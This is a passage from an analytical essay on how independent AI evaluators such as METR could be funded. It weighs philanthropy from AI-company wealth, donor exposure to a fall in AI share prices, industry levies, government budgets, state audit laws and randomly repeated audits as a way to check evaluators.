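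Anthropic went public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. For charities, the money raised matters less than the new market for shares that founders, employees and early investors already held. Listed shares are much easier to turn into donations than private shares, which can be hard to sell. Insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can do this.

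*Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity and that nonprofits are preparing to expand. In October the company itself announced a public benefit fund that will hold 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing valuation. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it can give to nonprofits or hand out money directly. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

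Many Anthropic employees are donors too, and the company says about half of its staff take part in donation matching. An earlier programme, open to the company's first hires, matched gifts three to one, so $1 million from an employee became $4 million for a charity. A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson puts at about $130 billion.

It is far from clear that much of this money will reach evaluators. The only use Anthropic has suggested for its fund is helping with AI's effects on jobs, to which it has already committed $200 million. Olson reports that much of Anthropic's AI safety research will stay inside the company, while the fund makes other kinds of giving possible.

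Individual donors also have other interests. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, describes how a podcast prompted a wave of gifts to improve the lives of farm animals. The gifts totaled slightly more than the whole Canary award. Many people at Anthropic have ties to effective altruism, but effective altruists have long supported animal welfare and global health as well as AI safety. Some may also think evaluators already have enough money.

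### Money METR can't take

METR's rules exclude some of the richest new sources of funding. It does not accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out Anthropic's co-founders while they work there and all the employees who take part in matching. METR's ban on company money presumably also covers the public benefit fund, which belongs to Anthropic. METR would probably have to refuse money from the OpenAI Foundation as well, since the foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

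The rule still allows METR to receive some money that was made from Anthropic. A co-founder who had left the company could give to METR, and so could an outside investor. An Anthropic engineer could give to a pooled fund without choosing the recipients, and the fund's managers could then support METR. On a literal reading, nobody at Anthropic would have directed that gift. METR may apply its rule more strictly, but if pooled funds come to rely on donations from AI company employees, the difference between METR's income and Transluce's will be smaller than their policies suggest.

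The rule may cost METR a lot, judging by Transluce, which got 38% of its 2025 revenue from such donors. METR has $71 million in new commitments, so it can evidently manage without their money for now. A new evaluator without METR's reputation might find it much harder to turn such donors away.

Someone also has to choose where the money goes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each would direct $17 million to $33 million a year on average.

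Hazell explains that grantmakers not only read proposals but also think up new projects and find people to lead them. If the number of grantmakers doesn't grow with the money, they may favour large grants to organisations they already know, since a $20 million grant to METR takes much less work than ten $2 million grants to new groups. That would benefit METR but do less for the Forum's aim of having several evaluators at each company.

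### If AI shares fall

Much of this new wealth is in shares, whose price can change quickly. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to another Fortune article that month, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. Five percent of the company was worth $75 billion at the offer price and about $109 billion at the December 4 price, a difference nearly 900 times the size of the Canary award.

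*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely it is that the valuations or revenues of frontier AI companies will fall drastically, perhaps by 80%, within two years. Chen wrote the questions in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. This is a very rough basis for a forecast, but even a 10% chance deserves attention.

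On average, a 10% chance of losing 80% costs a donor 8%. An evaluator could live with that if its donors' fortunes were unrelated. With five such donors, each facing a separate 10% risk, the chance that all five would be hit is

0.1^5 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five hold mostly AI shares, the chance is close to one in ten. A long list of supporters therefore gives little protection if the same few companies made most of them rich. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who support most of the evaluators in the field, are also heavily exposed to AI.

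Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, describes the effective altruism movement as still recovering from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. FTX is an imperfect precedent for a fall in Anthropic's value, because it collapsed amid fraud and its founder's fortune disappeared almost entirely, whereas a company can lose 80% of its value and still be worth a great deal. At one-fifth of the listing valuation, Anthropic's 5% pledge would be worth $15 billion, more than 200 times the $72 million bill.

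So a crash would probably leave enough money in principle, but donors who feel poorer may cut whatever they haven't yet paid to evaluators. Pledged shares would lose value with the market, and dollar pledges may be harder to keep. METR and other evaluators could protect themselves by asking donors to pay early and by holding the proceeds in cash or a broad mix of investments. Donors would then give up any further rise in the share price, which may be a lot to ask of people who work in AI and believe in it.

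One of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter much, since safety funding might be worth less if AI had stalled. Slower progress could cause share prices to fall, and evaluators would then have fewer new dangers to test for. But Chen also suggests that a government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival. Anthropic's shares would then collapse while the technology kept advancing, and evaluators would lose donors but have as much work as before.

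Payments from AI companies would also be vulnerable to a crash. A company that had lost 80% of its revenue would look for savings, and a voluntary evaluation contract would be easy to cut. A levy based on revenue would raise less too. Government budgets are less closely tied to the AI industry, but Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, tax revenue would also fall.

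### A levy on the industry

Under a levy, AI companies would still pay for evaluation, but none would hire and pay its own evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a US scheme in which AI companies would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit and oversee auditors and assign them to companies. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market.

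Most of the protection comes from having the clearinghouse assign auditors. If Anthropic pays into a common pool and the clearinghouse picks the auditor, Anthropic can't replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one. In the formula above, d falls close to zero for any one company. The auditor would still want to please the clearinghouse, so the companies' influence over the clearinghouse would matter more. Frontier AI is a small industry, and a few companies acting together might press for lower fees or gentler auditors.

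The Federation compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and corporate accounts. Accounting is the closest match to its proposal. An American company chooses and pays its own auditor, but an independent board registers and inspects auditors, funded by a compulsory fee on public companies. The Federation's clearinghouse would also choose who audits whom.

Bak-Coleman points out that embedded evaluation resembles the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry, yet no power company can decline an inspector or stop paying because of a bad report. Industry money can therefore support strict inspection if the law sets the fee and gives inspectors the right to enter.

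The main weakness of the Federation's fee is that it would be opt-in. Suppose five companies split a $72 million bill equally, at $14.4 million each. If two pull out, the other three pay $24 million each, which gives them a new reason to leave. The two that left might also be the ones most in need of an audit. An opt-in scheme could still keep its members if joining brought benefits, such as easier compliance with state laws or cheaper insurance, or if customers insisted on accredited audits.

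The industry already has a voluntary pool, the AI Safety Fund, but its original $10 million or so would last about seven weeks at a spending rate of $72 million a year. Still, the fund shows that competitors will pay into a shared pool, at least while the amounts are small.

The Federation wants Congress to act because it thinks federal agencies are losing their independence. It cites two Supreme Court cases: *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. It proposes that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. This design protects auditors less from the White House than from the companies, because the clearinghouse would be a federal body, and a president who disliked an auditor's findings might be able to put pressure on it.

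### What governments pay for

Governments can afford evaluation more easily than any charity. In April 2023, Britain announced an initial £100 million, more than three times the Canary award, for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The United States started smaller, with Congress allowing up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 budget. These are founding sums, and both bodies have since changed their names and some of their priorities.

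Most of that money pays for the governments' own work and staff. Some reaches outside evaluators, including METR, through Britain's institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. The European contract matters mainly because it makes METR's methods available to a regulator that can now enforce its rules.

A government has no shares to protect and, unlike a donor, can give its inspectors legal powers. But it may have other interests, such as seeing its own country's AI companies succeed or buying their products for its armed forces. Political support can also disappear after an election. Founders Pledge evidently saw this risk in Britain when it paid for work to defend the country's AI safety policy.

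### Audits without a budget

Governments have done more to create demand for evaluation than to pay for it. OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but adds that no one was forcing OpenAI to act. The accord has helped create work for evaluators, but the companies have made their own payment arrangements. Anthropic pays Accenture, for instance, while METR's donors fund its work at Anthropic.

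State laws may create steadier demand. The Federation of American Scientists sees recent laws in California, New York and Connecticut, and the EU's AI Act, as signs that evaluation will become a core part of AI regulation. Illinois has gone furthest among the states. A law it enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

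Companies required to undergo an audit normally have to find and pay the auditor themselves, as they do for financial accounts. Unless Illinois sets up a fund or a levy, its law will probably lead the companies tested to pay more for evaluation. The sums may be modest. Suppose ten developers each bought a $2 million audit every year, at about ten times the rough cost of METR's November assessment. Together they would spend $20 million a year, a twentieth of what Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest.

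The law also creates a dilemma for METR. If METR did these audits for free, its donors would be paying for some of the world's most valuable companies to comply with the law. If it left the audits to others, firms that accept fees would do most of the legally required ones, and METR's strict rules would apply only to voluntary work. A levy could fund METR without making any company its client, but METR would probably have to change its rule against company funding to accept the money.

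### Dividing the bill

| Source | Size | Reliability | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | METR raised about $71 million in six months; AI wealth may add $40 billion a year for all causes | Varies with donors' interests and AI share prices | Donors may own shares in the companies |
| The company tested | Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Lasts while the company wants it or the law requires it | The company chooses the evaluator and can end the contract |
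| Industry levy | The AI Safety Fund, a voluntary pool, has raised over $10 million | Strong if compulsory, weak if opt-in | Companies may influence whoever runs the pool |
| Government | Britain began with £100 million, the United States with up to $10 million | Depends on elections and budgets | Politicians may favour domestic companies or dislike the findings |

A common way to divide the cost would be for philanthropists to pay for methods and other public goods, while companies or governments pay for routine testing. Once METR publishes a better way to measure an AI agent, every company and government can use it for free, so none of them has much reason to pay for it alone. A company has even less reason to fund a test that might make its own product look dangerous. An audit of one company's models, by contrast, has an obvious customer.

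Donors helped pay for Cybench, LAB-Bench and METR's time-horizon study, all of which others now use. Timing people on increasingly long tasks could soon cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and a single company seems unlikely to pay for that and then share the results with its competitors.

But testing and research are not so easy to separate. METR got the idea of assessing whole companies while it was evaluating GPT-5. An organisation that did only research might not have seen the need. Tests also go out of date so fast that little of the work is routine yet. A contractor paid a fixed fee to run last year's tests could fulfil its contract and still miss a new danger.

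Company payment also does the most harm to independence in routine testing, because the same customer comes back every year. If philanthropists leave routine testing entirely to evaluators paid by the companies, the public will get the least independent assessments of the models people actually use. The new AI fortunes could cover the $72 million a year, but donors still have a good reason to stay out, because free audits from charities would take away the companies' incentive to accept a levy.

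Donors could instead pay to check the checkers. Suppose companies or a levy paid for the 72 assessments a year estimated above, and a donor-funded team repeated one in ten of them, chosen at random. At $1 million each, that would cost about $7 million a year, less than METR spent in 2024. An evaluator that softened ten reports would face a chance of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

that the team would repeat at least one of them. The second team might still miss the problem, and two honest evaluators can disagree, so a difference would be a reason to look further, not proof of bias. The companies would also have to let the second team in at short notice, with the same access as the first. Anthropic and OpenAI have each admitted more than one evaluator, but on terms they agreed in advance, and a random check would need a standing right of entry that only a contract or a law could give.
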